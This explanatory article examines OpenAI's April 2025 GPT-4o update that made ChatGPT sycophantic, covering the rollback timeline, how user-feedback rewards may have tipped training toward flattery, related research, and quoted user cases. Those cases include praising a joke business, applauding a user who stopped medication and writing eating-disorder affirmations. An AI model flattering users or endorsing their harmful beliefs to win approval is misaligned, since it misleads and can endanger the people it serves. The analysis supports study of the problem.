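# What the April 2025 GPT-4o Rollback Shows About Approval-Seeking in Language Models

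## What happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025?

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. For more than a year it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the existing version with an updated one. By the end of that weekend, users had complained that the new version flattered them absurdly, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw it. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fed their anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published on 29 April.

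Praising a business idea and feeding someone's anger are not obviously the same behaviour, but the user may like either response. The model may have learned one general tendency to win approval, which appeared differently in different conversations, or several separate habits that each happened to please users.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Most research on it has looked at agreement. In a simple example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that the answer to a problem is 5, and the model agrees, though it would otherwise have answered 6.

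Praise can be excessive even when the user is right. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) describe an engineer who solves an easy arithmetic problem and is told "Great work!", with a remark about how an engineer must appreciate such clean arithmetic. They consider this excessive, though similar enthusiasm would suit a five-year-old. A model can also contradict a user and praise them extravagantly in the same answer.

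Emotional validation differs from praise because it endorses a user's feeling without judging their abilities or work. Vennemeyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "I understand why you feel that way." Such validation is often ordinary kindness, but it becomes sycophantic when, for example, someone is about to send a furious message over a misunderstanding and the reply offers only sympathy.

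The April version fell short of OpenAI's own Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave, which already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". According to the passages quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the substance of an answer to a factual question should stay the same whatever opinion the user attaches to it. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

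### How OpenAI trains and tests a chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The base model can continue a document but has no settled way of answering people. OpenAI then trains it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system gives each one a score, called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

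OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal matters as much as what it measures. In an invented example, two signals, correctness and user liking, each run from 0 to 1. A blunt correction scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for liking, and a flattering evasion scores 0.4 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.78 to 0.50. If correctness carries only 40%, the evasion wins by 0.70 to 0.54, and training pushes the model toward evasion instead.

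The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened what it called its "primary reward signal". Its account of the update didn't say how much weight each signal had.

Reward signals often rest on preference data, which records which of two or more answers people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method, describes the usual process. People compare several outputs, so they don't have to write a perfect answer themselves. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on the results,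 according to people involved who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report To Vima republished in 2026. A thumbs-up is a cruder record because the user rates one answer without comparing it to another.

A company can change how a chatbot answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt. These are written instructions that the company puts before each conversation to guide the model's behaviour and tone. OpenAI can rewrite them in minutes.

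Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product.

### One tendency or many habits

Reinforcement learning makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't determine what the model learns in order to produce them. So two quite different accounts can fit the same flattering chatbot.

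On one account, the model acquired an approval-seeking disposition, meaning a single learned tendency to win the user's approval that produces different behaviours in different situations, including new ones. On the other, it independently learned separate habits, such as praising plans or yielding to objections, with no common tendency behind them. The first account resembles a shop assistant who wants customers to like him and works out how to please each one. The second resembles an assistant whose manager has taught him to compliment every purchase, never dispute a complaint and sympathise with anyone who mentions a bad day. Customers could tell the two assistants apart only by making a request that none of these routines covered.

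The comparison has a limit, because a disposition in this sense need not involve wanting anything. Saying that a model has one means that its behaviours form a coherent pattern, whether or not it has desires.

A reward that favours pleasing answers in many kinds of conversation at once could in principle teach either. Taken literally, everyday descriptions of the episode tend to imply a single aim. Georgetown Law defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, and OpenAI wrote that its update "aimed to please the user". Neither organisation offers evidence that the model had one, and both were probably just using ordinary language for a chatbot that flattered people.

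### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Decoder (2025) reported that by Saturday he was also admitting that the model still "glazes too much", slang for flattering people.

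Complaints piled up over the weekend. On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reproduces the post. The plural "updates", like the "still" of the day before, puts the start of the problem before 25 April.

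Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was the fastest fix available. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published the leaked old and new prompts side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The new prompt was a stopgap while the company prepared to withdraw the model.

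The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped the models. On Tuesday Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day (TechRadar, 2025). OpenAI published its first explanation the same day and a much longer one on Friday 2 May. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second post is the main public source on how OpenAI trained and reviewed the update, though OpenAI described its findings about the cause as an early assessment.

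*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation from November 2025 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives the internal names of the two versions. OpenAI called the withdrawn version HH and the earlier version it restored GG. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's release notes list a GPT-4o update on 27 March. GG was therefore one of the "last couple" of updates that Altman had just called sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an older one. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026.

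### The decision to launch

HH was one of many versions of GPT-4o that engineers had built with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that spring, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

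OpenAI's own account is similar. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that the company runs before any user sees a model, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. Users in the A/B tests also seemed to like the model. But some experienced staff said it felt slightly off after doing "vibe checks", in which they talk to a new model at length and judge how it comes across.

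OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It was researching related issues, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and a model that flatters a well-meaning user would pass them easily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

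The A/B tests were also a weak check because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had added a reward built from the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings should do well in a test that counts their ratings. OpenAI could not tell from a good result whether people liked the answers because they were better or because they were more flattering.

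OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the unease of a few experts. In its 2 May post, it called this "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it did cancel a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had regressed on deception and on asking users for permission, as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

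Accounts differ on how clear the warning was in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too quick to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

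The two versions may be compatible if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But the newspaper's version is based on several employees' accounts, and it describes a more specific warning than "slightly off" suggests. According to the newspaper, the team noticed both the model's tendency to prolong conversations and its excessive validation, at a stage when nothing in the release process measured any kind of sycophancy numerically.

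## Was one change to the reward responsible?

OpenAI never described a single isolated cause. It published two explanations three days apart, several employees added their own remarks, and in November the New York Times reported what the company's teams had concluded. Nearly all of these accounts mention users' reactions, but they differ on how much those reactions explain.

In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, had already made a similar guess in a post quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025). She thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere.

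In its post of 2 May, OpenAI listed changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the training data, "among others". Its early assessment was that each had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, and that the user feedback signal, its one example, had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The post doesn't explain how fresher data might have contributed.

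Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the simplest account. On Monday 28 April, the teams that worked on ChatGPT held an emergency meeting, examined the components of HH and "discovered the culprit": the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

The newspaper's account probably isn't independent of the 2 May post, since both seem to draw on the same internal inquiry. OpenAI stated the findings much more tentatively. The newspaper's phrase "too much weight" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the user feedback signal counted for too much in reinforcement learning, or that the training data contained too many exchanges that users had liked.

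OpenAI's two posts also seem to conflict on whether this use of ratings was new. On 29 April, the company described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it already did. On 2 May, it called the reward based on those ratings "additional". According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe took the second post to mean that the company had never added a reward of this kind before.

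Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if it had previously used ratings in some other way, such as choosing between finished versions of a model. OpenAI's August 2024 release notes offer some support for this, announcing a version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", judging by experiments and qualitative feedback. So users' approval already influenced GPT-4o eight months before the April update.

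Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, pointed to a cause outside training. According to Georgetown Law, he wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI said that its new system prompt relieved much of the problem. But an instruction not to flatter can suppress flattery whatever caused it, so the new prompt's success doesn't show that the old one caused the problem.

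Discussing the episode on OpenAI's podcast in July, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described a "very complicated mix of reward models" and said that training a model to earn more thumbs-up could make it sycophantic if the company balanced the mix incorrectly (OpenAI, 2025). Chen emphasised user feedback, but he was describing a problem with the balance between signals, not the effect of one signal alone.

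### Testing one ingredient at a time

The direct way to find the cause would be an ablation, which means retraining HH without one of the three changes OpenAI named and measuring whether the sycophancy fell. Doing this for each change would take three extra models. Training all eight combinations would also show whether some changes mattered only alongside others.

OpenAI has published no such test. According to its 2 May post, its engineers often test many small adjustments separately before a launch and then combine them into one model. Those tests could not have identified the cause of the sycophancy because they included no evaluation for it. A change could look beneficial on every available measure and still make the model more flattering. Testing changes separately would also miss an effect that appeared only when engineers combined them.

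The teams in the war room may have run a removal test privately, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe the teams' method. Mowshowitz complained at the time that OpenAI had said much more about why it should have caught the problem than about how the problem arose.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested a similar reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on users' approval. They measured approval by the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would earn a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights they fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in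 the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate model earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive model 28% more. Their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Both models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also said "bye" more often, in 2.0% of the moderate model's messages and 2.8% of the aggressive model's, compared with 0.72% of the baseline's. In one conversation, the aggressive model repeatedly wished a good day to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

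The three versions were otherwise trained identically, so Han and colleagues could attribute these differences to the reward for hearts. Their experiment shows that one reward based on users' reactions can change a model's tone, farewells and helpfulness together. But they did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of HH's flattery came from thumbs ratings.

OpenAI's testers thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going, whereas the Meta models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations early. Thumbs ratings may reward different things from hearts. But OpenAI's release notes for 25 April also describe the model as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes, which suggests that OpenAI made HH more talkative on purpose. HH's persistence may have come from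 that adjustment and its flattery from the user feedback signal, or both may have had several causes. Only a removal test could show which change caused which behaviour.

### How one weight can change many answers

An invented example shows how a single change to the reward could have such varied effects. Suppose that two signals score every answer. The primary reward signal has weight 1 − w and the user feedback signal has weight w. In each conversation the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher by a margin m, and the user feedback signal scores the flattering answer higher by a margin u. Overall, the candid answer leads by

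(1 − w)m − wu.

Flattery wins when this number is negative. That happens when wu is greater than (1 − w)m, or, after rearranging, when

w > m/(m + u).

The table applies the formula to three invented conversations. Positive numbers mean the candid answer scores higher, and negative numbers mean the flattering one does.

| Conversation | m | u | Lead at w = 0.1 | Lead at w = 0.3 | Lead at w = 0.5 | Lead at w = 0.7 | Flips at |
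|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows a weak poem | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | w = 0.2 |
| User disputes a correct answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | w = 0.4 |
| User plans to stop taking prescribed medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | w = 0.6 |

If the developer raises w from 0.1 to 0.3, the model starts to praise weak poems but otherwise behaves as before. At 0.5 it also gives in when users dispute correct answers, and at 0.7 it also encourages people to stop their medicine. Raising w can produce all three behaviours without a common motive, because each conversation has its own threshold. Someone who compared only the models at 0.1 and 0.7 would see the behaviours appear together and might well infer such a motive.

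The number of behaviours that change depends on the margins as well as the size of the adjustment. Moving w from 0.41 to 0.59 flips none of the three conversations, but moving it from 0.39 to 0.41 flips one. If hundreds of kinds of conversation had thresholds just above the current weight, a tiny increase would change them all, so a wide change in behaviour is poor evidence of a large change in training.

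Thresholds also help explain OpenAI's remark that its changes had looked beneficial individually. Suppose w is 0.25 and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by 0.06. Any one of them raises w to 0.31, which changes no result in the table. All three raise it to 0.43, and the model begins to give up correct answers. Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, so their influence would have been less direct. But the example shows how changes that seem harmless when tested separately can do damage together.

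None of this rules out an approval-seeking disposition. A model that earns rewards for flattery in all three conversations might learn three habits or one more general tendency that covers them all. Mowshowitz suggests that enough reward for sycophancy may produce "a generalized drive" toward such behavior, which would be very difficult to remove, but he reports no test of this.

Some evidence suggests that real margins vary as they do in the example. For *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

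They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more responses, which optimises harder for the same reward, made the winner more likely to repeat the user's mistake where the reward favoured agreement and less likely where it favoured correction. These weren't OpenAI's reward models, and the prompts were about facts rather than feelings or business plans. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a reward which sometimes favours agreement will favour it everywhere.

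Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response. Someone who believes something false may prefer an answer that agrees with them because they think it is correct, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, so if the researchers are right, the user feedback signal would be especially exposed to this problem.

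### Adding a push or weakening a restraint

Raising w in the example both increases the reward for flattery and reduces the reward for candour. A developer could do either without the other. They could add a reward that favours flattery and leave the others alone, which gives the model a new incentive to flatter, or they could reduce the weight on a signal that penalises flattery, which weakens an existing deterrent.

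In its 2 May account, OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which would push a model towards flattery. It also wrote that the primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check". That only makes sense if GPT-4o already had some tendency to flatter, or if something else in its training encouraged one.

The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues makes the difference more exact. They analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that rewards high-scoring answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. If there are only two possible answers, their result becomes

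odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(βg).

Here g is the flattering answer's total reward minus the candid answer's, and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If the restraint vanishes and nothing else rewards flattery, g is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the model flatters exactly as often as it did before reinforcement learning. It flatters more often than that only if g is positive, which requires something in the reward to favour flattery. Comparing HH with the same model before reinforcement learning could therefore reveal something about the cause, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

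Under the formula, the effect of raising w also depends on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. In the poem conversation, raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 moves g from −0.05 to 0.05. If β is 10, another invented number, a model that originally flattered weak poets 1% of the time would do so 0.6% of the time after training with the lower weight and 1.6% with the higher, a difference few users would notice. A model that originally flattered them half the time would do so 38% of the time with the lower weight and 62% with the higher. Shapira and colleagues prove the general point that this kind of training has little effect where the starting model almost always responds the same way. The breadth of the April change may therefore partly reflect how many kinds of conversation GPT-4o had previously responded to inconsistently, which depends on its earlier training.

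Adding a reward signal that encourages agreeableness may weaken the effect of signals that restrain it, even when the developer leaves their weights unchanged. In *Lecture 9* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Nathan Lambert reads OpenAI's account as a case in which the user signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. A model that already gets most answers right may have much more to gain from being more agreeable than from being more correct.

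The Meta experiment fits this idea. Han and colleagues never reduced the weight on helpfulness, yet helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. They attributed the drop to a limited "optimization budget" in training, which means that effort used to earn hearts is no longer available for helpfulness and safety. The same thing could have happened to GPT-4o. Even if OpenAI didn't change its primary reward signal, that signal might have had less influence on the finished model.

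### The restored version was sycophantic too

An explanation based only on the new signal has another problem, because Altman complained about GG, the late-March version, as well as HH. The Hustle's *Sycophancy is making bots too nice*, citing Ars Technica, dates users' complaints to March, and eWeek traces the sycophancy to the 27 March update.

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces a post from 18 April, a week before the release of HH, in which a user called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". The post is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was testing new versions on some users and this one may have been among them.

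The problem may be older than GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but they don't say whether the emails arrived before or after the update on the 27th. OpenAI's release notes describe the March version as more intuitive and collaborative and better at grasping what users meant, but they don't mention any new reward, so they don't help to explain GG's behaviour.

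This argument depends on which version OpenAI restored, and the evidence favours GG, the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as the restored version. OpenAI's notes for 29 April say that the company reverted "the most recent update", and the update before that was the one of 27 March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead names the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, in which case GG's sycophancy would tell us little about what remained after the rollback. But there had been another update in January, so returning to the November version would have meant undoing three updates.

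The newsletter's mistake, if it is one, may have come from how OpenAI names its models. OpenAI released the March version to software developers under the general name chatgpt-4o-latest and said that a version with a date in its name would follow. Someone looking for the previous dated version could easily have chosen the November one.

If OpenAI did restore GG, the rollback was a crude test of what caused the sycophancy, because it removed every April change at once. Any sycophancy that remained could not have come from the new user feedback signal. The sycophancy that disappeared could have come from any of the changes, including the system message that McLaughlin mentioned, so the signal can explain at most the difference between GG and HH.

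Users' approval might still explain more than that. OpenAI had favoured versions that users preferred since at least August 2024, and its statement of 29 April suggests that ratings had already played some part in training. GG may have become sycophantic through those older channels, with the April signal adding to the effect. In that case, the sycophancy would have built up over time from several sources rather than come from one new reward. The breadth of the April change would also be less surprising. If GPT-4o was already inclined to flatter in many kinds of conversation, and the primary reward signal was only just preventing it, slightly weakening that signal's influence could have been enough.

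## How wide was the change in behaviour, and how well was it measured?

The April update's effect on behaviour could have been broad in two ways. The model could have flattered people about many topics, such as business, health and relationships. It could also have pleased them through many behaviours, such as praising them, agreeing with them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

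Praising users' plans on many topics is weak evidence that a model has an approval-seeking disposition. A single habit of praising whatever the user proposes would lead it to praise plans to open a café, start a diet or get a divorce. That habit would not explain why a model also abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, or eggs on an angry user. A model that does all of these has learned either several habits or something more general.

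Some observers almost immediately saw a single aim behind the behaviour. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said the model "so clearly has different goals" from the ones OpenAI wanted. He said this the day before the rollback, when most of the public evidence was screenshots from a few days of use.

### The cases users reported

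In the best-documented case, a Reddit user pitched ChatGPT a joke business selling "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea "genius". VentureBeat (2025) also described the idea as a gag. According to the title of the user's post, ChatGPT recommended investing $30,000. Willison quoted the reply at length and linked to the prompt, which the user had shared, so other people could try it. ChatGPT also complimented the user on having thought through production, safety and marketing, which suggests the pitch was quite detailed and some of the praise may have been fair.

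In another deliberate test, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user "mockingly" asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it "has potential". They don't name the user or give the rest of the answer. The phrase is fairly mild on its own, and a sensible adviser might say the same before listing the problems.

Ordinary users were flattered too. Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and found its responses increasingly over the top. It called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Another user, who was apparently not testing ChatGPT, remarked that a vase reminded him of a picture by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek. ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

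Two of the health cases are easy to confuse because both involve someone who had stopped taking medication. In one, a user said they had come off their "meds" and had a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." CNN (2025) reports both the user's message and the reply. Gerken traces the exchange to Reddit in the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* and adds that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. It is unknown whether the user had really stopped their medication.

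The other was a deliberate test. On 28 April the X account @AISafetyMemes posted a prompt from an imaginary user who had stopped their medication and left their family, believing that the family had made radio signals come through the walls. VentureBeat (2025) reported that day that ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before. If the account ran the test on the day it posted the result, the new system prompt had not prevented this kind of answer.

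In a third health case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating that state. ChatGPT wrote affirmations including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits Bloomberg with the story. The answer was dangerous, but the user had requested such affirmations, so a model that followed instructions too readily might have written the same thing even if it had no tendency to seek approval.

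The evidence about relationships is second-hand. Reddit user DepthHour1669 wrote that a friend had been asking ChatGPT for help with a relationship. The user said ChatGPT used to be good at this, but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that they should break up. VentureBeat quotes the post, which doesn't include any of ChatGPT's words.

Several other cases fall outside these topics. Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145. Another user invented a moral dilemma in which they had saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. Live Science credits Mashable with that story and reproduces an X post from 27 April. Some outlets wrote that ChatGPT applauded the choice, but the reply quoted by CNN is less enthusiastic and declines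 to judge the user rather than praising them: "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing."

The account @IndieQuickTake posted screenshots of a conversation that it said ended with "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". VentureBeat repeats this description but not the reply, so its readers can't judge whether the description was accurate.

### How many behaviours do the cases show?

The public cases give much better evidence for some of the behaviours OpenAI listed on 2 May than for others. The only concrete example for anger seems to be a user's claim that ChatGPT praised them for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. DIGIT, a technology news site, mentions the claim without naming the user or quoting ChatGPT's answer.

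| Behaviour | Best public case | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive praise | Goldman's outline; the stick business | Ordinary use; deliberate test |
| Endorsing a false belief | Radio signals in the walls | Deliberate test |
| Validating doubts or negative feelings | The friend's relationship | Ordinary use, second-hand |
| Urging impulsive acts | The friend told to break up | Ordinary use, second-hand |
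| Fuelling anger | The request for directions | User's claim, circumstances unknown |
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | None | |

Most of the better-documented replies contain praise, even when something else makes them dangerous. ChatGPT said it was "proud" of both users who said they had stopped their medication. When a user complained that it had become sycophantic, it rightly agreed, but added the excessive compliment that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". A single habit of congratulating users on whatever they had just said could explain all of these replies. It would not explain the advice to break up, but nobody has published that conversation.

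One complaint suggests a fixed habit of flattery rather than a flexible desire to please. The X user @signulll wrote that the new version was "ignoring custom instructions", the preferences that users can save for ChatGPT to follow. If those instructions asked for less flattery and users got more, the model was failing to adapt to what would win their approval. But @signulll gave no example, and a model can ignore instructions for many other reasons.

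The missing case in the last row of the table may only reflect what people choose to share. A screenshot of a chatbot calling a revolting business idea genius is funnier than one of a chatbot changing a correct date after a user objects. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, said he thought people were talking about GPT-4o because it was very bad at being a sycophant, and that skilful flattery would be harder to detect. The screenshots therefore probably overrepresent crude praise and miss subtler changes.

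### What the screenshots and OpenAI's list leave out

If each of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had sent one message, a type of reply that occurred once in a million times would have appeared 500 times that week. A dozen striking examples of sycophancy therefore show that the model could produce such replies, but not how often it did so, or whether it did so more often than the March version, which was also sycophantic.

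A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages, saved memories or custom instructions that encouraged the answer. Even the screenshot's date may not be enough to identify which system wrote the answer, because the rollout and rollback were gradual and OpenAI changed the system prompt in between. All users had HH with its original prompt for little more than two days.

OpenAI was in a better position to judge, because it had spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback and could compare HH with earlier versions. But in its first statement, it called the update only "overly flattering or agreeable". It published the longer list three days later, without giving rates or examples or explaining how it had identified each behaviour. The list deserves some weight because companies rarely exaggerate the faults of their own products, but it may rest partly on the same screenshots everyone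 else had seen.

OpenAI's pre-release tests don't show how much sycophancy changed, because none of them tracked it. The company tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health, but published no results for HH. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users shortly after the rollback that the company was still building more detailed measures of sycophancy.

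There appears to be no published test of sycophancy in HH itself.

Several outside tests came close to measuring the change. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) describes a benchmark that Thacker and a friend built in response to the incident. Its prompts cover subjects such as pseudoscience, paranoia and co-dependence, and test whether a model challenges a doubtful assumption. Thacker published it on 30 April, after the rollback had finished for free users, and his description doesn't identify a particular version of GPT-4o.

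The name "GPT-4o" could refer to several versions of the model, because OpenAI had made five major updates to it in ChatGPT within a year. This ambiguity affects Myra Cheng and other researchers' study of personal advice, which VentureBeat covered after the backlash as a test of "GPT-4o". A result can count as a measurement of HH, the April version, only if the researchers specify that they tested that version.

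### What a proper measurement would have needed

The basic experiment would have been to give both GG and HH the same prompts, repeating each prompt several times because answers vary, and have raters score the replies without knowing which version produced them. OpenAI could still do this if it has kept both models.

The raters would need to score each behaviour separately. For example, *Syco-bench*, a benchmark by the developer Tim Duffy, has four separate tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, shifts towards the user's position, favours an idea because the user proposed it, or plays along with delusions. Scores on one test only weakly predict scores on another, so an overall average could hide which behaviours had changed.

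*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found something similar in three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The paper rates the rise as a small effect overall, but it was concentrated in particular categories and model variants. If HH had followed that pattern, its average might have looked tolerable while its answers about, say, medication had become much worse.

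Separate scores require more prompts. Suppose that in one kind of conversation GG flatters users 10% of the time and HH does so 20% of the time. With 20 independent prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily produce or hide a gap of 10 points. With 200 prompts, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the gap becomes fairly clear. Five behaviours across five topics make 25 combinations, which at 200 prompts each means 5,000 prompts for each version, a lot for a volunteer but not for OpenAI.

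The experiment would also have to separate the effect of the model from that of its system prompt. *Syco-bench* runs models with and without the prompts that companies use in their own chat products. A similar test of the April update would run both GG and HH with the old prompt and with its replacement. If HH flattered users more than GG with both prompts, the prompt alone could not explain the difference.

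Testing a model with a similar name through another channel or at a later date would be a poor substitute for testing the rolled-back version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025, run through the API, the channel software developers use. GPT-5's results reversed completely between the two dates, while GPT-4o's stayed roughly the same.

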